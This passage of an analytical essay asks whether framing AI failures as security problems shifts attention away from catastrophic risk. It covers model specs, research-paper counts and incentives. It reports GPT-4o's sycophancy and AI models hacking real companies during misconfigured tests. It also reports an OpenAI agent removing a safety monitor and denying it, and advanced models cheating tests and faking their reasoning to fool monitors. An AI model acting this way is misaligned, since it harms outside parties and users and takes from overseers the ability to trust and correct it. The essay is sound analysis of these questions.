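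The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models increasingly need good judgement where their instructions run out, and organises the guidance around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), these are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None of them concerns OpenAI's own reputation. Harm minimisation includes taking account of the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, so both can cover people who never use the product.

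This is weak evidence that OpenAI's priorities have changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the editions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He did notice that OpenAI now explains its root-level rules, which neither users nor developers can override, with less emphasis on physical harm and more on exposing private information or breaking the law. Those are real harms to people, but they can also get a company sued, so readers can't tell from the text which concern came first.

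The new edition also lists different sources of risk. The old list had misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The new one has manipulation by third parties, harmful instructions from users or developers, and failures originating with GPT, OpenAI's name for its models. Two of the three sources are now other people, where previously only one was. OpenAI has merged misaligned goals with execution errors and split harmful instructions in two, so it may consider the same dangers as before. Mowshowitz would have kept misaligned goals separate from execution errors, with good reason, because a model that deletes a file by mistake needs a different remedy from one that deletes it to hide something.

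Anthropic is more explicit about its own interests. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it asks Claude to weigh the legal, financial and reputational harm that Claude's conduct could cause the company. It says its interests should otherwise get no special weight. For example, if Claude would help a journalist with a critical story about another company, it should give the same help with one about Anthropic.

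That safeguard deals with the most obvious abuse, but a model that weighs its maker's reputation could still refuse a harmless request because the answer would look bad in a screenshot. OpenAI treats reputation as the company's concern and leaves less of that weighing to the model. Both companies explain why their reputation matters without referring to an attacker. Both documents describe what the companies want their models to do, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text.

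### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. In one widely shared exchange, it praised a user who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

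OpenAI published an unusually detailed explanation of the update that May. Companies train chatbots partly with reward signals, which score the model's answers. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to click thumbs-up when an answer pleases them, and OpenAI believed that the new signal had weakened an older one that limited flattery. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

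As Microsoft had done with Tay, OpenAI let users' reactions shape its chatbot, and the chatbot got worse. Tay's users were hostile, so Microsoft could describe the failure as a coordinated attack. ChatGPT's users had only clicked on the answers they liked, so there was no adversary for OpenAI to find, and blocking those users would have helped nobody.

Most of the defences that companies sell or test as security would also have missed the flattery. Telling a chatbot about a medical decision is not a forbidden request, so a jailbreak benchmark would not cover it, and a filter for hate or profanity would let warm praise through. OpenAI still acted without labelling the episode a security problem. It treated it as a serious product fault, reversed the change within days, and promised to consider such behaviour when deciding whether to release a model. The flattery was so obvious that people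 posted examples to mock it, and the ridicule gave OpenAI a reason to hurry that subtler flattery might not have.

Emotional dependence is harder to recognise and may lead to far worse harm. De and colleagues cite a lawsuit filed in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April. His parents alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him over several months. In its reply that November, OpenAI attributed his death at least partly to his misuse of the product and pointed to its terms, which forbid users from bypassing safety measures.

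That defence, whatever its legal merits, shows a problem with the term "jailbreak", which covers both a distressed teenager who gets past a safeguard and a prankster looking for a screenshot. Security usually means protecting someone from an intruder, but in this case the teenager was both the intruder and the person who needed protection.

OpenAI's 2026 rules approach such cases through honesty and human agency. Constantin reports that, under these rules, models should not tell people what they think people want to hear. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which OpenAI gives the example of a user about to send an angry email. GPT can point out that the user might regret it, but should not treat its guess about the user's later feelings as a decision the user has already made. This is sensible advice for emails, but it is less clear what a model should do when someone has thought it over and wants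 to be left alone with a chatbot that agrees with them.

### Tests that reached real companies

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies found that their models had broken into other people's computers. AI companies routinely test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, usually by giving it a simulated network to attack. Anthropic disclosed its four cases between 30 July and 9 September. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but somebody had misconfigured the tests and left the test systems connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, from which programmers might have installed it.

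CNN reported in August that a Meta model, like Anthropic's, had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

In a company's account of an attack, the company is usually the victim, but in these events the AI companies ran the tests and outsiders were the victims. Anthropic's term, "cybersecurity incident", is accurate from the victims' point of view, because something got into their systems without permission. But the testers wanted the model to attack a pretend target, and nobody intended it to attack a real one.

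The obvious remedy is to disconnect the tests from the internet. That would have protected the outside companies even if the models had behaved the same way, and a report that treated the events purely as security failures might have stopped there. Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, went further and judged the models' recklessness to be misaligned behaviour, though it found no sign that they had tried to conceal what they were doing.

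This second judgement matters outside the tests because a model that ignores signs of damage when it thinks nothing is real could do the same while working for a customer, where there is no simulation for a network engineer to disconnect. The models still don't deserve all the blame, because their instructions were false. A human security tester given the same instructions might also have mistaken a strange-looking server for part of the exercise, at least for a while.

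Under OpenAI's new rules, as quoted by Mowshowitz, "GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real", even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless somebody explicitly instructs it otherwise. Mowshowitz asks why the rule mentions only side effects. The question matters in cases like Anthropic's, where breaking into a system was the task itself. The exception for explicit instructions also leaves a gap, since testers who believe they have built a simulation are likely to tell the model so.

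Constantin describes another failure with no outside attacker. A week before the new rules appeared, OpenAI said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A security department would recognise the pattern, because a dishonest employee might do the same. Some safety researchers plan for this by treating the model as a possible adversary, much as a bank requires two signatures on a large payment without accusing anyone of theft. They design monitoring that should work even if the model is trying to deceive them.

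Treating failures as attacks can therefore draw attention to a harm as well as away from it. Security methods protect users and outsiders from the company's product when the model is the suspected adversary, but if the suspect is a user, they may protect the product from the people it is supposed to serve.

### From safety to security in Britain

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests advanced models, often before companies release them, and advises ministers on the risks. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published the same week by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, said the institute would now concentrate on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government explicitly excluded bias and freedom of speech from the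 institute's focus.

The group's main objection was that an exclusive focus on misuse ignores accidents. It compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane but not about whether the aeroplane is safe. As governments and companies hand over more decisions to AI, a malfunction in a water system, an electricity grid or a financial market could be devastating even if nobody meant any harm. The group was less troubled by the name, which it thought American politicians could copy as long as the corresponding American institute kept studying both misuse and technical faults.

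Defenders said much less had changed than the critics feared. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time, said the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. One argument for leaving bias to others is that Britain already had equality and data protection regulators with legal powers, which the institute lacked. A small team of technical specialists may also do more good by studying weapons and cyberattacks, which few other public bodies are equipped to test for.

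Later events partly support the defenders. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research into keeping AI systems under human control and acting as their developers intend. A misaligned model has no human perpetrator, so the institute was still supporting work on that kind of harm after it changed its name. The Center for AI Policy's fear about accidents has not come true in the form it predicted, at least for the most serious accidents.

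The decision to exclude bias fits an idea of harm that leaves out people whom a system hurts while working normally. If a recruitment tool marks down women's applications, the applicants lose jobs even though nobody attacked the tool. The other regulators can investigate the employer, but they do not have the institute's early access to new models or its technical staff.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, raise a different objection. They cite the renamed institute as one of several government bodies that measure what AI models can do in general instead of checking whether a particular system is safe for a particular job. On their view, the old name was misleading too. They also warn that putting security threats ahead of safety hazards can damage security, since an unreliable military system is easier for an enemy to exploit.

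### What "AI safety" ought to cover

The Center for AI Policy describes the political background to the British dispute. Some people had come to use "AI safety" for things like emotional harm, a highly partisan subject in the United States. When the same term covers nerve agents and upsetting remarks, its opponents can easily attack the concern about remarks and use that to discredit safety work on nerve agents.

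That is one argument for limiting AI safety to catastrophes. Another is that catastrophic harm may be impossible to reverse, and a third is that people who disagree about nearly everything else can agree that it would be bad. A narrow definition also prevents a company from counting a profanity filter as safety work. Cisco's list uses a broader definition and puts swearing in the same group of "safety harms" as weapons of mass destruction.

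In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the wide definition, which they call the Safety Conception. Under it, a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Most people in the field would probably accept this definition if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many act on a different one. Philosophers call the definition people think they use the manifest concept, and the one that actually guides them the operative concept. In AI safety, the operative concept often covers only catastrophic risks from future systems, and people who follow it treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal or as a separate subject.

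Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept it would be best to have, an approach called conceptual engineering. They give two main reasons for the wide one. First, it reveals continuities between research communities that seldom work together. For instance, testing whether a model will produce hate speech has much in common with testing whether it will explain how to make a dangerous chemical. Second, it would lead people to judge each project by how much harm it prevents, without first asking which tradition it belongs to. The label also influences whom governments invite as experts and what researchers are expected to read.

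The table applies the wide definition, the narrow one and the ordinary meaning of security to six hypothetical cases.

| Case | All harm | Catastrophe only | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a model to make a biological weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People lose control of a powerful model | Yes | Yes | Only if the model counts as an adversary |
| Hidden text makes an assistant forward private email | Yes | No | Yes |
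| A chatbot's flattery persuades a user to stop taking medication | Yes | No | No |
| A recruitment tool marks down women's applications | Yes | No | No |
| A chatbot swears at a customer who asked it to | Only if embarrassing the company counts as harm | No | Only if the customer counts as an adversary |

The last case is awkward for the wide definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are concerned with harm to people and society, but their wording does not specify whose harm counts. A company could argue that damage to its reputation is a harm from deploying AI, and that its competitor filter is therefore safety research. Judging the filter on its merits, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend, would lead to the conclusion that it prevents very little harm, but only if somebody makes the comparison. The narrow definition avoids this problem, but it excludes the recruitment tool and the flattering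 chatbot along with the swearing.

Khlaaf and Myers West use "safety" as engineers do for power stations and aircraft, to mean preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a hazardous way. An engineer starts with a particular use and asks what could go wrong, how often, and how much risk is tolerable. One common standard sets four levels for how often a safety function may fail when needed, the strictest being no more than once in 10,000 times. A worn part, a confused operator or a saboteur can cause the failure.

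They accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the prestige of engineering terms while changing their meaning. A safety case, for example, is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. AI companies have applied the term to claims about general-purpose models that could be deployed almost anywhere. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also criticise the field's habits, but they see its growing attachment to safety engineering as one of the problems. Both pairs agree, however, that something can be a safety problem without an attacker or a catastrophe.

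Khlaaf and Myers West also draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered the analysis of technological risk, to address who should decide which risks to accept. Starr observed that people can add up harm in different ways. To someone who cares most about individuals, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, although the total number of lost days is the same. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate such outcomes but leave the decision to society.

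No international body has yet agreed on how much risk from AI is tolerable, so companies mostly decide for themselves. Starr's distinction suggests why a company's totals can mislead. A chatbot that mildly annoys a million people may have a similar total to one that ruins a single life, and the annoyance will probably generate more complaints.

### Protecting the laboratory or the system

"AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from people who try to manipulate them, or using AI to attack and defend ordinary computers. Since about 2025 it has increasingly meant preventing foreign governments from stealing models from the companies that build them. Some practitioners who secure AI systems in everyday use worry that this third meaning is crowding out the first.

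In securitization theory's terms, the referent object, or the thing to be protected, has moved from the system to the laboratory, and the protective measures have changed with it. A company that fears theft will vet its staff, restrict access to its buildings and encrypt its models. These measures do not help the user of an email assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a message. They also would not stop someone from poisoning the data a hospital uses to train a model, or from posting a free model online that runs malicious code on the computer of anyone who downloads it.

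But protecting a laboratory also protects people outside it. A thief who copies a powerful model can remove its safeguards and use it against people anywhere, in the attacks its maker tried to prevent. The theft of a model that can help design weapons would endanger far more people than most hijacked assistants do. The practitioners' complaint is strongest where officials or companies speak of "AI security" as if guarding the laboratory also dealt with every other risk.

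Governments have confused these two kinds of protection before. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while keeping a spare key for investigators with legal authority. Officials presented strong encryption without such a key as a threat to national security, by which they meant the state's ability to listen. Critics, who used security to mean the privacy of the people on the phone, replied that any way in for the police might also become a way in for criminals. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users block the government's access, and by 1996 the plan had collapsed.

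AI could produce a similar conflict over secrecy. Restricting what outsiders can learn about a model makes it harder to steal or copy, but also makes it harder for independent researchers to discover that hidden text can hijack the model or that it flatters people who are ill. A government that regards the model as a strategic asset may accept this trade-off, although the undiscovered flaws would harm the model's users.

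## Whether the framing takes money and attention from catastrophic risk

A company that treats a rude chatbot as a security problem may have less money and attention left for a model that could help someone make a weapon or escape human control. This worry combines three claims: companies spend more on embarrassing failures than on catastrophic ones, framing the embarrassing failures as attacks leads them to do so, and work on catastrophic risk gets less as a result. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a shop might buy a profanity filter because its managers dislike swearing, with money that would never have gone to research on biological weapons.

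Checking the claim about spending would require budgets that show which harm each item addresses. A researcher could test whether attack framing matters by comparing companies that described similar failures differently, as Sierra and DPD did, and checking whether those that blamed an attacker spent more afterwards. The claim about catastrophic risk is the hardest to check because it depends on what a company would otherwise have done. A record of a safety team losing staff or equipment to a brand protection project would be good evidence for it.

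### What the spending figures cover

Established security companies have paid large sums for start-ups that protect AI systems. F5, which sells products for managing and protecting network traffic, agreed in September 2025 to buy CalypsoAI, a maker of guardrails and testing tools, for $180 million. The same month, the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Pangea, which protects AI applications and agents, for a reported $260 million. These prices are more than a year old, and buyers often don't disclose what they pay.

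Individual grants and programmes for research on catastrophic risk have been smaller. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) mentions £59 million from a British government agency for Safeguarded AI, a programme that seeks mathematical guarantees that an AI system is safe. Britain's Alignment Project began with more than £15 million. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, said in early 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on one round of grants for technical safety research.

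Start-up prices and research grants measure different things, so comparing them does not show that the market values brand protection more than human survival. The price of a start-up reflects the profits its buyer expects over many years, and the money goes to the start-up's owners. A research grant pays for salaries and computers over a fixed period. Neither figure includes what AI companies spend on their own safety staff. Most importantly, AI security firms mainly sell protection for data and agents. A bank that buys a guardrail to stop an assistant from forwarding customers' records is protecting its customers, even if the same product also blocks swearing.

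Retailers, banks and airlines pay for most guardrails, whereas governments, charities and a few AI companies pay for most research on catastrophic risk. A retailer that cancelled its profanity filter would probably spend the money on another part of its business. Guardrails could more plausibly take money and attention from catastrophic risk research inside an AI company, where the same managers decide about both. Bug bounties show little sign of this, since Anthropic and OpenAI have offered $25,000 for weapons jailbreaks and nothing for rude answers.

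Safety research also needs computing power (compute). *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. The baseline assumes that 50 per cent goes to capability research, 45 per cent to customers and 5 per cent to safety research. Gan also cites one leading company's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

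A guardrail runs while a model is answering customers, so its compute would normally come from the share used to serve them. If Gan's shares are even roughly right, capability research competes with safety research for compute much more than any filter does. This competition is hard to observe from outside because, as Gan notes, some safety research also makes models more capable.

In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning AI much more intelligent than people. Jan Leike, who had helped to lead that work, resigned in May 2024. He said that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". His complaint was about competition from products, not from brand protection.

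### What companies publish about safety

Published papers are easier to count than budgets. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a public archive of research papers, then assigned each paper to the best-fitting category. They included only research relevant to large-scale accidents or misuse, which excluded studies of stereotypes or personal privacy, for example. They also judged how each kind of research might affect a company's reputation.

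| Topic | Papers | Likely effect on the company's reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Training with human feedback | 31 | Fewer offensive or insensitive answers |
| Interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers) | 19 | Little effect on customers, but attracts technical staff |
| Robustness (behaving well in unusual situations) | 10 | Fewer incidents like Bing's threats |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Helps the company claim that its models are safe |
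| Power-seeking | 3 | Small, because most of the danger lies in the future |
| Honesty | 3 | Greater trust, especially in fields such as medicine |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 2 | Little public attention |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Fewer damaging leaks of personal information |
| Deliberately misaligned models, built for study | 1 | Little benefit, and publicity could alarm people |

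They also found no papers on the risk from AI systems interacting with each other, or on control, which means preventing a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned.

The table is some evidence that reputation steers research. Work that makes chatbots less offensive is at the top, and building a deceptive model to study it is at the bottom. But training with human feedback also makes chatbots much more useful, which Delaney and colleagues consider its largest benefit to a company, so the count can't show whether companies do this work to avoid scandal or to sell a better product. The count also misses unpublished research, which may be common in robustness because a paper on how to resist attackers could help them.

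Brand protection does not seem to have taken over published AI research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found only four papers on moderation and filtering among 1,178 on safety and reliability. A language model had identified those 1,178 from 9,439 papers on generative AI, published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. One might expect many more papers on content filters if fear of embarrassment dominated companies' research. The count is weak evidence about spending, however, because product teams may build filters without writing papers about them.

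The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and their attention to bias declined. In a keyword search, only about 4 per cent of their generative AI papers dealt with risks in use, such as misinformation, persuasion, or errors in medicine and finance, compared with 6 per cent for the universities. Adjusted for each institution's share of the authors, the number of papers on misinformation was 8 for the companies and 53 for the universities. No paper from either group covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

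Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives and the influence of people worried about human extinction have drawn research away from the harm that products do now. They say the people worried about extinction see the model itself as the main source of danger. Their evidence on motives is mostly circumstantial. Attack framing might have the opposite effect and draw money and attention away from catastrophic risk.

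A larger count could be read as evidence that safety research neglects catastrophic risk. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, with Serena Oduro, 2026) examined 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Language models sorted the papers by title and abstract, and a second model and one of the researchers checked samples of the results. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 422 were mainly about red teaming, about 15 times as many as the 28 on control, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk combined.

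Silva and Oduro are too strict in treating those 28 papers as the field's entire output on catastrophic risk. Each paper had only one main category, so a study of jailbreaks for weapons instructions would probably count as red teaming. Interpretability, the largest category with 761 papers, could help reveal a model that deceives its developers. AI companies also publish much of their safety work on their own websites, which a count of conference papers does not include. Still, these conferences accepted only two papers mainly about control in six years.

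Estimates of the field's size depend on how safety research is defined. Silva and Oduro found 1,282 safety papers in 2025, while *Brainrot* (2026), which covers many of the same conferences, used a broader definition and found more than 2,000, or about 12 per cent of all papers. Only ten of about 18,000 papers that year dealt with threats to users' minds, such as addiction or the loss of skills, which rarely look like an attack or a catastrophe.

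None of these studies sorts papers by whether they address embarrassing or catastrophic failures, and most safety research would be hard to sort that way. A method for making a model follow its developer's rules can be used to prevent both insults and recipes for nerve gas.

### Why a company may put scandals first

Even a company that judged the risks correctly could rank scandals above disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has twelve scandals a year and that each costs it $2 million in lost sales and staff time, for a total of $24 million. Suppose also that its model has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster costing $100 billion. Society's expected loss, the chance multiplied by the cost, is $100 million a year.

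The company's own expected loss is much smaller, because it cannot lose more than it has. If it is worth $10 billion, the disaster would bankrupt it and other people would bear the remaining $90 billion.

| Who is counting | Twelve scandals | Disaster | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 12 × $2 million = $24 million | 0.1% × $10 billion = $10 million | Scandals |
| Society | $24 million | 0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million | Disaster |

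Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court cannot collect damages that a company cannot pay. Nobody in the example acted in bad faith or misjudged the odds. The company would rank the disaster first only if it put the yearly chance above 0.24 per cent, the point at which its expected loss reaches $24 million. Society's expected loss reaches that amount at a yearly chance of 0.024 per cent.

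The effect of each project also matters. Suppose that for $5 million a year the company could either prevent half its scandals or reduce the chance of disaster by a fifth. Preventing the scandals would save it $12 million. Reducing the chance of disaster would save society $20 million but the company only $2 million, so the company would lose $3 million on that project and would turn it down even if it never had a scandal.

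In this example, the company underspends on preventing disasters because other people would bear most of the cost, not because avoiding scandals uses up the money. Requiring it to insure against the full $100 billion would change its priorities more than persuading it to care less about scandals.

Framing scandals as attacks could lead the company to spend either more or less on preventing them. If the public blamed the attacker and each scandal cost only $1 million, preventing half of them would save $6 million instead of $12 million, so the company would have less reason to prevent them. But if the framing gave it access to the security budget, it might spend more. A company that learned to excuse its failures could even spend less on both scandals and catastrophic risk.

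The example leaves out some important factors. Some of the sales a company loses in a scandal go to its competitors, so society may lose much less than $24 million. A disaster could kill people, including the company's own staff, and executives may care about that far beyond its effect on the company's finances. The founders of several leading AI companies said they wanted to reduce such risks. Delaney and colleagues left these values out of their analysis because they could not tell how the values would affect research choices and thought the companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes rose.

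### Inoffensive chatbots and the case for alignment

Work on mild failures could also damage the reputation of work on grave ones. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained this worry in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022). He defines alignment as the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want. He worked on it mainly because he put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, at about 10 to 20 per cent.

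Companies were using alignment techniques to make chatbots cautious and inoffensive. Christiano feared that people frustrated by those chatbots would come to think alignment meant "making AI systems inoffensive", and then oppose all of it. In his view, alignment would let developers decide whether a model produced sexual content or discussed politics, and they could make different choices. He wanted to keep those choices separate from the decision not to release a system with a significant risk of killing everyone, which he thought everybody should accept.

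Some replies to Christiano's post suggest that the confusion had already begun. One commenter complained that alignment had turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics" and asked whether anyone still cared about extinction. Christiano answered that honesty and helpfulness had each mattered more than political correctness in the alignment work on ChatGPT. Another commenter described a backlash after Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for its image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0. According to this commenter, people had begun to think they should train their own models. The commenter knew of someone who had bought an expensive machine to do so and had heard rumours of a second.

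A few comments cannot show how common such reactions are, but others later noticed something similar. Willison found developers who dismissed prompt injection because they disliked censorship, and the Center for AI Policy warned that including emotional harm in "AI safety" made the whole subject easier to attack. The pattern is more believable because these observers had different aims, though none of them measured it.

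If a company calls its filter for political jokes "alignment", annoyed users may turn against alignment research. If it calls the filter "security", they may become suspicious of security warnings, including warnings about stolen email. The company could avoid both problems by telling users that it has chosen not to offer political jokes. One person who replied to Christiano wanted OpenAI to do something similar by stating in ChatGPT itself that the model reflected the preferences of raters OpenAI had selected.

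### Does talk of extinction hide present harm?

Other critics make the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public discusses extreme risks, disputes the editorial and also cites a *Washington Post* article that called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical". Some critics add that talk of extinction helps technology companies, because a company that warns about future superintelligence may face fewer questions about its current products.

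Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants in the first and third were American, and those in the second were split equally between the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening passage, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times* to keep the style consistent.

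Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential threats changed the average ratings.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
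| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. In the first study they also made people slightly more worried about immediate harm, the opposite of what distraction would do. Of the results in the table, only those two and the +0.25 in Study 3 remained statistically significant after a correction for the 69 hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi had registered in advance.

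The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2. Its corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The larger Study 3 did not replicate the fall, so it may have been chance. In Study 3, people in every group considered AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so, but thought the two would have about the same impact if they happened.

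These experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, so they cannot show the effect of years of news coverage, or how a minister with limited time for AI policy would divide it. The public can take on a second worry more easily than a minister can find more time or a company can expand its budget. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary that welcomed the result, argues that people should generally assume that claims of one worry distracting from another are false, but concedes that distraction sometimes happens.

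Hoes and Gilardi also tested only whether catastrophe crowds out present harms, whereas the worry about attack framing is that lesser failures crowd out catastrophe. Results from the group that read about present harms could in principle help to answer this, but they report in detail only the effects of the headlines about existential risk. The present harms were also things like bias and lost jobs, and nobody read about a "hacked" chatbot that insulted a customer. A new experiment would have to show people the same incident described once as an attack and once as a fault.

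Silva and Oduro counted conference papers and found that research on AI ethics stayed at roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the total while safety's share grew thirteenfold, so safety did not grow by taking share from ethics. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, however, ethics had fallen to 4.2 per cent by 2025.

The two researchers see a clearer imbalance in the published frameworks that leading AI companies use to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Most of these set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. Most of the frameworks would not be triggered by a chatbot that swears, either. They are evidence that companies have not forgotten about catastrophe, at least on paper.

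### What small failures can teach

Work on mild failures may also help prevent grave ones. Christiano thought existing models were useful for testing alignment techniques because they often did things their designers did not want. He was especially interested in training them to be honest, which he expected to become harder and more important once people could no longer check a model's claims.

Unlearning is an example of a tool that spread from an ordinary problem to a grave one. According to Delaney and colleagues, it first attracted interest because European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and a company cannot easily retrain a model every time somebody asks. Researchers later used unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge about biology and hacking. In one experiment, it reduced a model's score on these subjects almost to the level of guessing, with little loss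 of other abilities.

Anthropic's weapons filters take the same general approach as commercial guardrails, but with much narrower rules. A vendor that learns to run a profanity filter quickly and cheaply has solved part of the engineering problem for a weapons filter, but not the hardest part, which is withstanding people willing to spend months looking for a way through.

Embarrassing failures can also serve as early warnings. When a chatbot threatens a journalist or praises Hitler, the public learns that its maker cannot reliably control it, usually before the model is capable of much worse. Millions of users look for such failures without pay, and people can understand a screenshot without a technical explanation. The company also has a strong reason to respond quickly. A developer that cannot stop its model from insulting people should at least have to explain why it expects to control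 a more powerful one.

A small failure is a useful warning only if the company looks for its cause. If the company only filters out the offensive words, the screenshots may stop, but the model stays the same and the company loses the chance to learn from the failure. Framing the failure as an attack makes this response more likely, because it directs attention to the user.

Public ridicule also misses failures that stay private, such as when a model gives a competent answer to a would-be poisoner and nobody else finds out. An absence of scandals might mean that a model is safe, that its filters are good, or that the people who know about its failures have reasons to keep quiet.

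### Models that companies hesitate to release

Events in late 2026 made both arguments harder to defend. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

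More capable models get better at cheating on the tests that earn them rewards in training, even if this means bypassing a safeguard. Companies have monitored models by reading the reasoning the models write before they answer, but the sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a false version to satisfy the people checking it. One researcher warned that once models can successfully trick people, many existing methods "sort of go out the window".

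Tools that companies developed for small failures offer limited help against catastrophic risks. Guardrails are designed for dangers that come from a user's request or hidden text and are visible in the model's answer. They can still stop a person who asks an advanced model for help with a weapon. But if the model is trying to evade its monitors, a detector trained on users' jailbreaks may have nothing to recognise. Control research is meant for such a model, but it barely appears in the counts of published papers.

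Embarrassing failures have a somewhat better record as warnings. GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 was a mild, public case of a model scoring well without doing what its developer wanted, and the cheating that Mills describes is a more dangerous version of the same problem. Anyone who treated the flattery only as an embarrassing product fault would have missed the connection. Embarrassment is less useful as a warning of hidden reasoning, because monitors who are given a plausible false story see nothing obviously embarrassing.

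The 2026 test break-ins were also embarrassing, but that warning came only after the models had entered other people's systems. The companies uncovered the break-ins through their own investigations and disclosed them.

None of this shows that effort on embarrassing outputs caused the problem. The explanations Mills reports are the training methods, the lack of technical solutions, and employees' fear that executives will choose profit over safety. Brand protection and an obsession with jailbreaks are not among them, although people discussing whether to release a model might not think to mention a profanity filter. The companies' leaders also do not seem to have overlooked catastrophic risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development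 was becoming too fast to keep safe.

Attention alone may therefore achieve little if each company still expects to lose money or fall behind by waiting. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security. That security work slowed the development of a powerful model, so the two concerns can support each other.

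Some people inside the companies would prefer to keep the most powerful models for internal use and sell only selected products made with them. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Keeping models internal would also end warnings from the public. Users could not embarrass a company by exposing the failures of a model they had no access to, and evidence of misbehavior would exist mainly in the company's own records.
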